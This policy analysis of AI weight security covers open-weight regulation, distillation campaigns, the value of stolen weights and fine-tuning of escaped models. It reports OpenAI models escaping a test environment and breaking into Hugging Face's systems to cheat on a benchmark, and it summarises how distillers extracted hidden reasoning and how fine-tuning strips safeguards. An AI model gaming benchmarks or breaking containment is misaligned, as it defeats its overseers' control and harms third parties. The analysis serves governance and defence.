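The EU AI Act treats open models more leniently than closed ones. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. It exempts models under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A licence with many restrictions may not qualify. Bengio and colleagues note that people do not usually count Meta's Llama models as open source, partly because of such restrictions.

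The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, a category that begins at 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they plan to publish the weights, but the Act does not forbid publication.

The compute threshold also misses many of the best open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which was among the strongest when it came out in January 2026, took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train. Its estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are all between 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP. All four fall below the threshold, though the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, which took 86 times as much compute to train by Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights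 per token, so by the formula 6ND it would pass the EU threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens, which is less than a fifth of the training text in the earlier example.

The proposed international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have covered all of these models if their developers' governments had signed it. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, like California's, would probably have covered none of the four models that came before K3.

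The United States came close to controlling weights directly. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of the rule concerned chips, but it also required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of certain models abroad. The licence requirement covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless they were less powerful than the most powerful published model. Published weights were exempt. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, as Gomes recounts.

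The exemption for weaker closed models resembles the one in the EU's code of practice, so in both systems every strong open release reduces the number of closed models that developers have to protect. But because published weights were also exempt, a company that needed permission to send a powerful model to one foreign customer could have published it for everyone without permission. A training-only regime that copied this approach would stop unapproved transfers to individual recipients while still letting developers release the same weights worldwide.

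The American government decided in 2024 that it did not yet have enough evidence to restrict open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, recommended that the government build its ability to monitor open-weight models and act if they became more dangerous, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

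K3 reopened the question, and by late July 2026 the Trump administration had weighed sanctions against Chinese companies accused of copying American models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. Interconnects quotes earlier Axios reporting that officials had also considered putting Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accept liability for a breach. All of these measures were still under discussion at the end of July. Most of them concerned who in America could do business with Chinese companies or use their models, so they would not have stopped a foreign criminal from downloading K3.

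In the week of K3's launch, President Xi Jinping committed China's AI industry to open source in a speech at the World AI Conference. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) presented K3 as an achievement of the city. Interconnects takes this to mean that Chinese officials follow the risks closely and do not think current models are dangerous enough to keep private. If so, they might oppose releasing a more dangerous model, but nobody outside the government knows how dangerous it would have to be.

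### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, dozens of American companies signed an open letter against restrictions. The published text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Nvidia and Meta signed, as did OpenAI and Google, which keep most of their own models closed, but Anthropic did not.

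Much of the letter is about economics. With open weights, a start-up or a hospital can adapt an advanced model without paying to train one, keep its data on its own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. Competition between many companies also keeps prices down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with most of this in a reply on the company's website. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and said Anthropic had never asked for a ban.

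Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that the benefits of open release are greatest in poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. A country without such data centres cannot train its own models, but it can download a small one and adapt it to its own language and laws instead of sending its citizens' data to a foreign company.

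The letter also makes an argument about security, which matters more for controls on training. It accepts that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and that defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and run themselves. It adds that closed models can fail too, in ways outsiders cannot see, and that having only a few of them would leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

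An incident from the same month supports this. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs because the material looked dangerous. Hugging Face used open models instead. The case shows that safeguards can hinder defenders when they are responding to an attack. However, a developer could also avoid this problem without releasing the weights to everyone, by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses less, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

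Amodei doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers in every field. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly with easily bought materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop, manufacture and distribute even when everything goes well. The case for openness is stronger in software, because a defender can fix a flaw in hours once it is found. But the Firefox exploits relied on the delay between writing a fix and getting it to users.

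Gomes also argues that restrictions would move the risk elsewhere, because people who cannot get a model legally will use smuggled chips, unapproved tools or suppliers in countries with weaker rules, where nobody is checking. There is good evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 heads of cybersecurity, 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had forbidden. But this evidence does not show that evasion cancels out the benefit of restrictions. A person who wants to build a weapon would probably avoid supervised channels whether or not other people had to use them.

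Gomes prefers allowing wide distribution of weights and putting controls into the chips that run them. This might work better than trying to stop publication, but the controls would no longer apply only to training.

### Restricting only the most dangerous models

The main argument for caution is that a developer who withholds a harmless model by mistake can release it later, but cannot recall a dangerous one after publishing it. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence of safety before an open release than before a closed one, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* agrees that the margin of safety has to be different. As of November 2026, however, it reports that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open models.

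One proposed test is marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from models and other tools people already have. This is a fair way to judge a single release. In July 2026, for example, stopping a model no better than GLM-5.2 would have achieved little. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10 per cent, every one may look acceptable, yet the risk at the end is 2.6 times what it was at the start. A regulator would have to compare each model with a fixed standard as well as with the one before.

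Amodei proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. The tests would show whether a particular model was too dangerous to release openly, so nobody would have to decide that in advance.

The signatories of the open letter also want evaluation, but they want rules to address "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against acting too early. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, say closer scrutiny of open models could let the largest companies write rules that keep out competitors. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from restrictions on free ones, while Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models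 to run. Both sides' motives are suspect, so they do not help much in deciding who is right.

Waiting for demonstrated harm works well for products that a company can recall, but by the time published weights are shown to be dangerous, copies are already widespread. A test before release avoids this problem if its result can stop the release. The assessment of K3 could not have stopped that model's release, whatever it found.

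Interconnects, which supports open models, takes a position between the two camps. It argues that the risks have been exaggerated so far, and that even publishing a model like Claude Mythos in July 2026 would have done relatively little damage. But it expects much stronger models, and says it would be safest for the best ones to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. It opposes heavy restrictions because they would delay open models only slightly and might persuade governments that they no longer had to prepare.

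This is probably right about restrictions in one country. An American rule that kept American developers from publishing weights would have had no effect on K3. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because it is at risk from them too. A government that did agree could enforce a rule on publishing much more easily than a limit on training. A developer would have to put the model on a public website to break the rule, so the government would not have to search for hidden data centres.

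## Capabilities that spread without the weights

Even if every developer kept its weights perfectly secure and every government enforced a ban on publishing dangerous ones, other developers could still reproduce many of those models' capabilities. They could train their own models on a frontier model's answers, or find out how its developer trained it and use the same methods.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is usually harmless. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, gives the example of Google distilling its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash.

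In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives one possible next word a 60 per cent chance and another 40 per cent, the student learns both numbers from a single example. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that this requires access to the inside of the teacher, but training on the teacher's text does not. The text contains less information because it shows only the words the teacher picked. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that most of what people now call distillation is this simpler kind. A developer sends a very large number of questions through ordinary accounts, saves the answers and trains its own model to predict them.

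According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, a teacher can also filter errors out of training data. It can grade the student's work during reinforcement learning too, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The steps of the teacher's reasoning are the most useful outputs, so many American developers hide them from customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

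Weight security does not prevent any of this. Anthropic has traced 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, and CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes of text, roughly the size of the weight file in the earlier example. A limit on outgoing data could not have stopped this text, because it left as answers to customers, which the limit has to let through.

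### What a student learns

The best public example comes from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek distilled into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science:

| Model | Weights used per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
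|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's skill at mathematics but scored little better than chance on the four-option science questions. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for the science scores severalfold, and for the mathematics scores at least a hundredfold. Narrow skills with a recognisable method therefore seem to transfer well, and broad knowledge much less well. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, also tend to recall facts less well. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

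Imitation is also a poor substitute for learning by trial and error, which a model usually needs to do to reason well in many different settings. The student's developer therefore still needs to run large-scale reinforcement learning.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research suggesting that distillation can produce capable student models with weaker limits on their use than the teacher has. If the student's developer then publishes it, anyone can download a model with those abilities, even though the teacher's weights stayed secure.

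### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. It says distillation is the core of these companies' development and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

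American developers do not allow access from China, so the companies allegedly went through cloud providers, through services that pass requests on to many models, and through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them between teams. The advisory recommends that American developers watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, share what they find with each other, and subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers. Honest customers suspected by mistake could then get worse answers too.

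The advisory also calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, notes that investors had concluded from this figure that a frontier model could be cheap.

The advisory's entries on individual companies name the models each one used and the skills it wanted. Moonshot AI, for example, allegedly took software engineering and mathematics skills from Claude and GPT models. But the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI include no account records or logs that an outsider could check, and the DeepSeek entry contains an apparent mistake. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and another model, V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5 did not come out until that August. Later versions of V3 might explain the entry, but the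 advisory does not say so.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It identified DeepSeek's accounts by their shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and used records attached to the requests to trace them to particular researchers at the company. The 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a developer has to look for patterns across accounts to detect such a campaign. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns.

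China rejected the advisory the next day. The Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chen and Li also write that the advisory offered no evidence. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry objected to "unfounded accusations or smears" and that four of the six companies did not immediately reply to questions.

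An earlier statement about Kimi K3, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while calling the practice widespread in both countries. The agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to false accounts and broken terms of use. Arguing that distillation is widespread does not address that objection.

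### How much distillation narrows the gap

Analysts broadly agree that distillation helps, but that a company using it still has to do a lot of its own training. They disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' progress distillation explains.

Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today*, thinks distillation is becoming less important. It is most useful early in post-training, when a developer wants to give a model a start in a new field. The long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning that follows now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that a frontier model's answers are an excellent way to start a model reasoning but are far from the main driver of progress in China. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that if American companies cut off access permanently,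 the setback would be temporary and would hurt small independent developers most.

The advisory says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the timing. The agencies may have seen records of Moonshot AI collecting Fable 5's answers, but such records would not show how much the answers improved K3.

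CNAS argues that these companies would be making a remarkable strategic error if distillation were not benefiting them. This is good evidence that distillation is worth its cost, but shared subscriptions are cheap compared with training a model, so the benefit need not be very large. CNAS also says that the extracted tokens, even split three ways, exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. By Lambert's estimate, an equal third would be about 8 to 21 times as many, which is still a lot.

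A White House memo in April 2026 said that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A distilled model that does better than expected may also owe more to its developer's own training than its critics assume.

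Measuring how much distillation helps would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. The most useful estimate is therefore Epoch AI's, which Epoch calls a weak guess. For companies with a tenth of the frontier developers' compute, Epoch thinks distillation shrinks the gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. A fivefold saving, for example, would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to a twofold one. Open models now trail closed ones by about four months, and the lag would probably be longer without distillation.

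A developer can prevent distillation of its best model by not offering it to customers, though it then loses the income. Rationing access to American models would be less effective, because once one company has published a good model trained by distillation, others can distil from that one. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distil from.

### Training methods

Developers also learn from each other how to train models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that the compute language models needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a factor of about 2.8 per year. At that rate, a developer whose methods were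 three years out of date would need about 23 times as much compute as an up-to-date competitor for the same result, and would save the extra compute by copying the competitor's methods.

The saving could be smaller in practice. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, such as the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), help more as training runs get larger, so someone who copies them for a small run gains less than average.

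The report lists 44 ways to obtain such insights, compared with 38 for weights. The bigger difference is that a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while insights are in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. Many are short enough to explain in a conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit people and careless procedures. An employee can also accidentally reveal a method in a conference talk.

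The main way to protect insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up the work so that few people know a whole method. The report defines five security levels for insights, and the first two mostly require ordinary good practice. The top two may involve shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures disrupt research more than guarding weights does, because they affect how people work every day. A developer might therefore reasonably protect its weights to the fourth level and its insights only to the second.

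Some insights also spread through theft. In 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. But much of the spread is legal. Researchers change jobs and talk to friends, and outsiders work out methods from what a company publishes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several competitors had their own within months. Just learning that something is possible can persuade other companies to spend money on it.

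Epoch AI doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Frontier developers copy ideas too, and can use them on more chips. A copier also has to work out which reported methods work, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

### Which routes still need a training run

Someone with stolen or leaked weights can run the model without training anything. A developer who has only the model's answers, or the methods used to build it, still has to train a model, and the authorities could detect that training run. The regime can stop the run only if it exceeds the size threshold.

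Let C be the compute the original developer used, m the saving from copied methods and d the saving from distillation. If the savings multiply, the copier needs

C ÷ (m × d) FLOP.

For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, three years of copied methods (m = 23) and a fivefold saving from distillation reduce the compute needed to match it to about 9×10^23 FLOP. That is just below the proposed international ban at 10^24 and far below California's threshold of 10^26. The true requirement may be higher, because the two savings probably overlap and the fivefold figure is only an illustration. Either saving alone would leave the run above 10^24.

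Distillation needs much less compute if the developer starts from an existing model. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a student model with 32 billion weights on that many tokens takes 6 × 3.2×10^10 × 4×10^9, or about 8×10^20 FLOP. The eight-GPU server in the earlier example could do this in under four days, and the run would need no approval under the proposed agreement. Even training a model that uses as many weights per token as Kimi K3 on 400 billion tokens, Lambert's upper estimate, would take 2.5×10^23 FLOP, though reinforcement learning would add to that.

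| Route | New training needed | What a training control can do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, leak or open release | None | Nothing |
| Distillation into an existing model | About 10^21 to a few times 10^23 FLOP, plus any reinforcement learning | Little, unless the threshold is very low |
| Distillation while training a new model | A full run, perhaps several times smaller | Stop it if it exceeds the threshold |
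| Copied methods | A full run, about 2.8 times smaller for each year of progress copied | Stop it if it exceeds the threshold |

Shavit's training transcripts would also help against distillation in runs large enough to inspect. Inspectors who check the data could notice millions of answers from another company's model, and a government could refuse to allow their use.

Small runs are harder to control because any published model could be the student, and its developer has already done the pre-training. A government could count that earlier compute too, much as California includes later fine-tuning in a model's total. A student with 32 billion weights would then exceed 10^24 FLOP if its original training used more than about 5 trillion tokens. The distillation would be illegal, but inspectors would have little chance of finding a four-day job on one server.

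## What limits someone who holds escaped weights

Someone who has escaped weights can skip the training run but still has to run the model. Generating a token takes about 2N arithmetic operations for a model with N parameters, whether a thief or the developer runs it, so the number of chips the holder can get limits how much work the model can do. Having few chips does little to stop the holder from changing the model, because retraining a finished model or giving it new tools takes very little compute.

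### Inference is a cost that theft does not remove

A developer can improve a model by training it more or by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Someone who holds a copy of the weights gets the benefit of the extra training, but has to pay for the extra reasoning every time they use it.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that stolen weights may be losing value. If training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while the inference behind each task grows a hundredfold, a thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls every year, and still has to pay for all the inference. Inference would be most of the total cost for a thief who wanted to use the model as widely as the leading companies use theirs. Published weights would also matter less, because anyone using them would still have to pay for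 inference.

Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the inference compute improves a model about as much as five times the training compute. A hundred times the inference compute therefore improves it about as much as 25 times the training compute, but the same chips can then handle only 1 per cent as many tasks.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet that Ord assumes was its starting point, to find out how much recent progress depended on longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved the model's answers at a given length and taught it to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the first effect added 6 percentage points to its score and the second added 28. Across three benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63 to 92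 per cent of the gain. The comparison covers one model from one company, and outsiders lack the data to repeat it properly for later generations.

Ord softened the conclusion in October 2025. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says that the shift to inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. It places the imagined plateau in training at GPT-5 instead of GPT-4. It also adds an exception for thieves who care about only a few tasks. They can run a great deal of inference on each, so more models become good enough to be dangerous.

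### How much of the cost lasts

Later evidence on Ord's main premise is mixed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running benchmarks on models between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, an advanced science test, roughly half of the progress was associated with higher spending on inference. The share was much smaller on programming and competition mathematics, although Ord had found the largest effect in mathematics. The two methods measure different things, since Ord looked at one company adding reasoning to a model, while Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over a year and a half, during which developers also found ways to get the same score with less inference.

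Spending per task can also rise because the tasks get bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a person also takes longer and costs more on a longer job. It proposes measuring the AI's cost as a share of what a human would cost for the same work. If that share stays constant while models take on longer jobs, a thief pays more per job but gets more work done.

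Data from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this view. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs for a hacking or software task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, though with wide variation. AISI has tested this relationship only in those two fields.

The same research shows that someone who holds the weights but cannot pay for enough tokens does not get the model's full ability. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

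In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. At that price, the cost of inference hardly matters to someone who wants to do ten tasks, though a million tasks would be expensive.

The price of reaching a given score is also falling. Gundlach and colleagues find that it drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, even though running each year's best model costs 3 to 18 times more than running the previous year's. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites this fall in prices as its main reply to Ord, and adds that there is little data on reinforcement learning. Estimates of the rate vary enormously. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, calculates that the cost of a fixed score on one index falls by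 a median factor of 73 a year, but other ways of averaging the same data give factors of 27 and 32,000.

Most of the fall in the price of AI does not help someone who holds a single stolen model. For open models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes about 1.3-fold a year to cheaper hardware and about 3.2-fold to better algorithms, which include better training data and more efficient network designs. A thief has to switch to a newer model to benefit from better data and designs. The stolen model itself becomes cheaper to run only through better chips and software. At 1.3-fold a year, hardware alone would take more than 17 years to cut the cost a hundredfold. At 5- to 10-fold a year, someone who can switch models would wait two or three years for the same reduction. The falling price of AI therefore makes a given ability available to more people, but it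 also gives a thief less reason to keep using an old stolen model.

Extra inference can make up for a tenfold shortage of training but probably not for a thousandfold one, so the best weights are still worth stealing, even for someone with plenty of chips to run a weaker model. Ord worried that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it had 10,000 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla found no sign of an effect that large, writing as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposed the ban at 10^24. In every period, extra tokens eventually stopped helping, and models with more training did better at any given token budget. Models trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the science score that models trained with 10^25 reached with 111,000. That is about 14 times as many, although the study puts the ratio at about 25.

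### A thief with ten thousand chips

Suppose a developer has a million H100s for inference and a thief has ten thousand. Both run the model from the earlier example, which produces 6,000 tokens a second on every eight chips. The thief gets 7.5 million tokens a second, or about 650 billion a day, which is 1 per cent of the developer's output.

If a task takes 100,000 tokens, the thief can do 6.5 million tasks a day and the developer can do 650 million. If the model needs 100 times as much inference per task, or 10 million tokens, the thief can do 65,000 tasks a day and the developer can do 6.5 million. The thief can still do 1 per cent as much as the developer, but has less capacity to harm everyone else.

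A single 10-million-token task is still easy, taking about 11 hours at 250 tokens a second, the single-user speed in the earlier example. Someone with only the three linked servers (24 chips) needed to hold the file could complete about 155 of these tasks a day by running many at once.

These figures are upper limits, because long tasks slow the chips down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, a fortyfold range that depends on the length of the requests. If the thief's output were 40 times lower, the ten thousand chips would complete about 1,600 long tasks a day and the 24 chips about four. Even four attempts a day at designing a weapon or breaking into a bank would be a serious problem.

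Ten thousand chips are within reach of a large company or a state. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top developers. Renting it may get harder, though, because according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. States that cannot freely buy the best chips are also at a disadvantage, because they would get less work out of the same stolen weights with weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, though China has other sites.

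### Harms that need scale and harms that do not

Mass surveillance is the clearest case of a harm that needs many chips. Suppose a government wants a stolen frontier model to read 10,000 tokens (several thousand words) a day from each of 100 million people. That is a trillion tokens a day, about 1.5 times what the thief with ten thousand chips can process. If the model also had to reason at length about what it read and used 100 times as many tokens, the same chips could cover only about 650,000 people. A government would instead have a small model read everything and pass on only the suspicious messages. This makes surveillance feasible with fewer chips, but it means that the frontier model contributes less to it.

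Automated AI research needs scale too, though less than one might expect. Ten thousand chips could run 30,000 copies of the example model at once. If each result took 100 times as much reasoning, they would do the work of 300. The copies' experiments would also need chips, leaving fewer to run the copies themselves. The developer has a hundred times as many chips, so the thief is unlikely to overtake it with the stolen model. But the thief could, without overtaking the developer, find more efficient algorithms, which Barnett warns would weaken the compute threshold.

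The holder does not need to run the model at scale to design a weapon or write an exploit, because the model only has to succeed once and the result can be reused. One working exploit may give access to every unpatched computer. Ord's example of a misuse that more inference might make easier is getting information about chemical or biological weapons.

Extra inference compute probably adds more to the danger of software exploits than to the danger of weapons. AISI finds that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it succeeds. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A model cannot test a pathogen by reasoning for longer, because someone has to make it in a laboratory. Materials, equipment and practical skill limit that person far more than chips do. HealthBench does not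 measure weapons work, so its results are only indirect evidence, and a model that already knows enough to help with weapons may not need long reasoning.

If an attack on a company costs $60 in inference and one attempt in ten succeeds, each success costs $600 on average. A gang that earns more than that from a typical victim will keep attacking until it runs out of chips or victims. A hundredfold rise in the cost of inference would deter such a gang, because at $60,000 per success most small companies would no longer be worth attacking. It would matter much less to an intelligence service that wanted to break into one particular ministry.

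### Retraining an escaped model

A holder can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. This can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's safeguards. Developers often keep versions of a model from before its safety training, and a thief who takes one of those may not need to remove any safeguards.

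Researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. They often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. When other teams attack the same defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test so far. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had defended against tampering. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is not much of a threat. At least one attack succeeded against every model. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers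 harmful requests, all of them ended above 0.74. These models had at most 8 billion weights, so the result may not carry over exactly to the largest ones. But nobody has shown that size makes safeguards harder to remove, and anyone planning for a theft should assume that the safeguards will be removed.

Fine-tuning can also add abilities. In *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues turned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing open model, into a reasoning model with 1,000 examples. Each example paired a difficult question with a chain of reasoning collected from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. This training and a simple way of making the model think for longer raised its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 8 of the 30 problems to 17. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 49.0 to 59.6 per cent.

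At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, those 26 minutes come to about 7.5×10^18 FLOP, which the eight-GPU server could complete in less than an hour. The proposed international agreement would begin monitoring training runs at 10^22 FLOP, more than a thousand times higher. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it would separately ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A threshold low enough to cover a run this small would be implausible because it would also cover much student coursework.

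Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 examples and found that training on all of them helped little more than training on the best thousand, while a thousand chosen at random did much worse. This suggests that the model already had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed and learned from the examples how to apply it. The examples came from a model newer than Qwen2.5, so nobody could have made this improvement on the day Alibaba released Qwen2.5's weights. Someone who steals a model today may likewise be able to improve it next year with a method that does not yet exist, and the developer cannot test for that in advance.

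Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training works better than trying to suppress the knowledge afterwards, because a few steps of fine-tuning can bring suppressed knowledge back. *Open Technical Problems* describes an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of a model's training data. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training, and the model then withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

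But filtering has limits. The same model could answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer, so a holder could use a search tool to make up for some of the missing knowledge. Another attempt at filtering, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, had little effect. Filtering also suits whole fields of science better than hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker's main obstacle may be finding the right data.

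Filtering also takes the ability away from the developer. This is acceptable for a company that plans to publish a model and has no use for its knowledge of pathogens. It does not work for a licensed developer that trains a model for its dangerous ability, for instance to find software flaws before criminals do, because the model must then contain the ability a thief wants.

### Gains from tools after an escape

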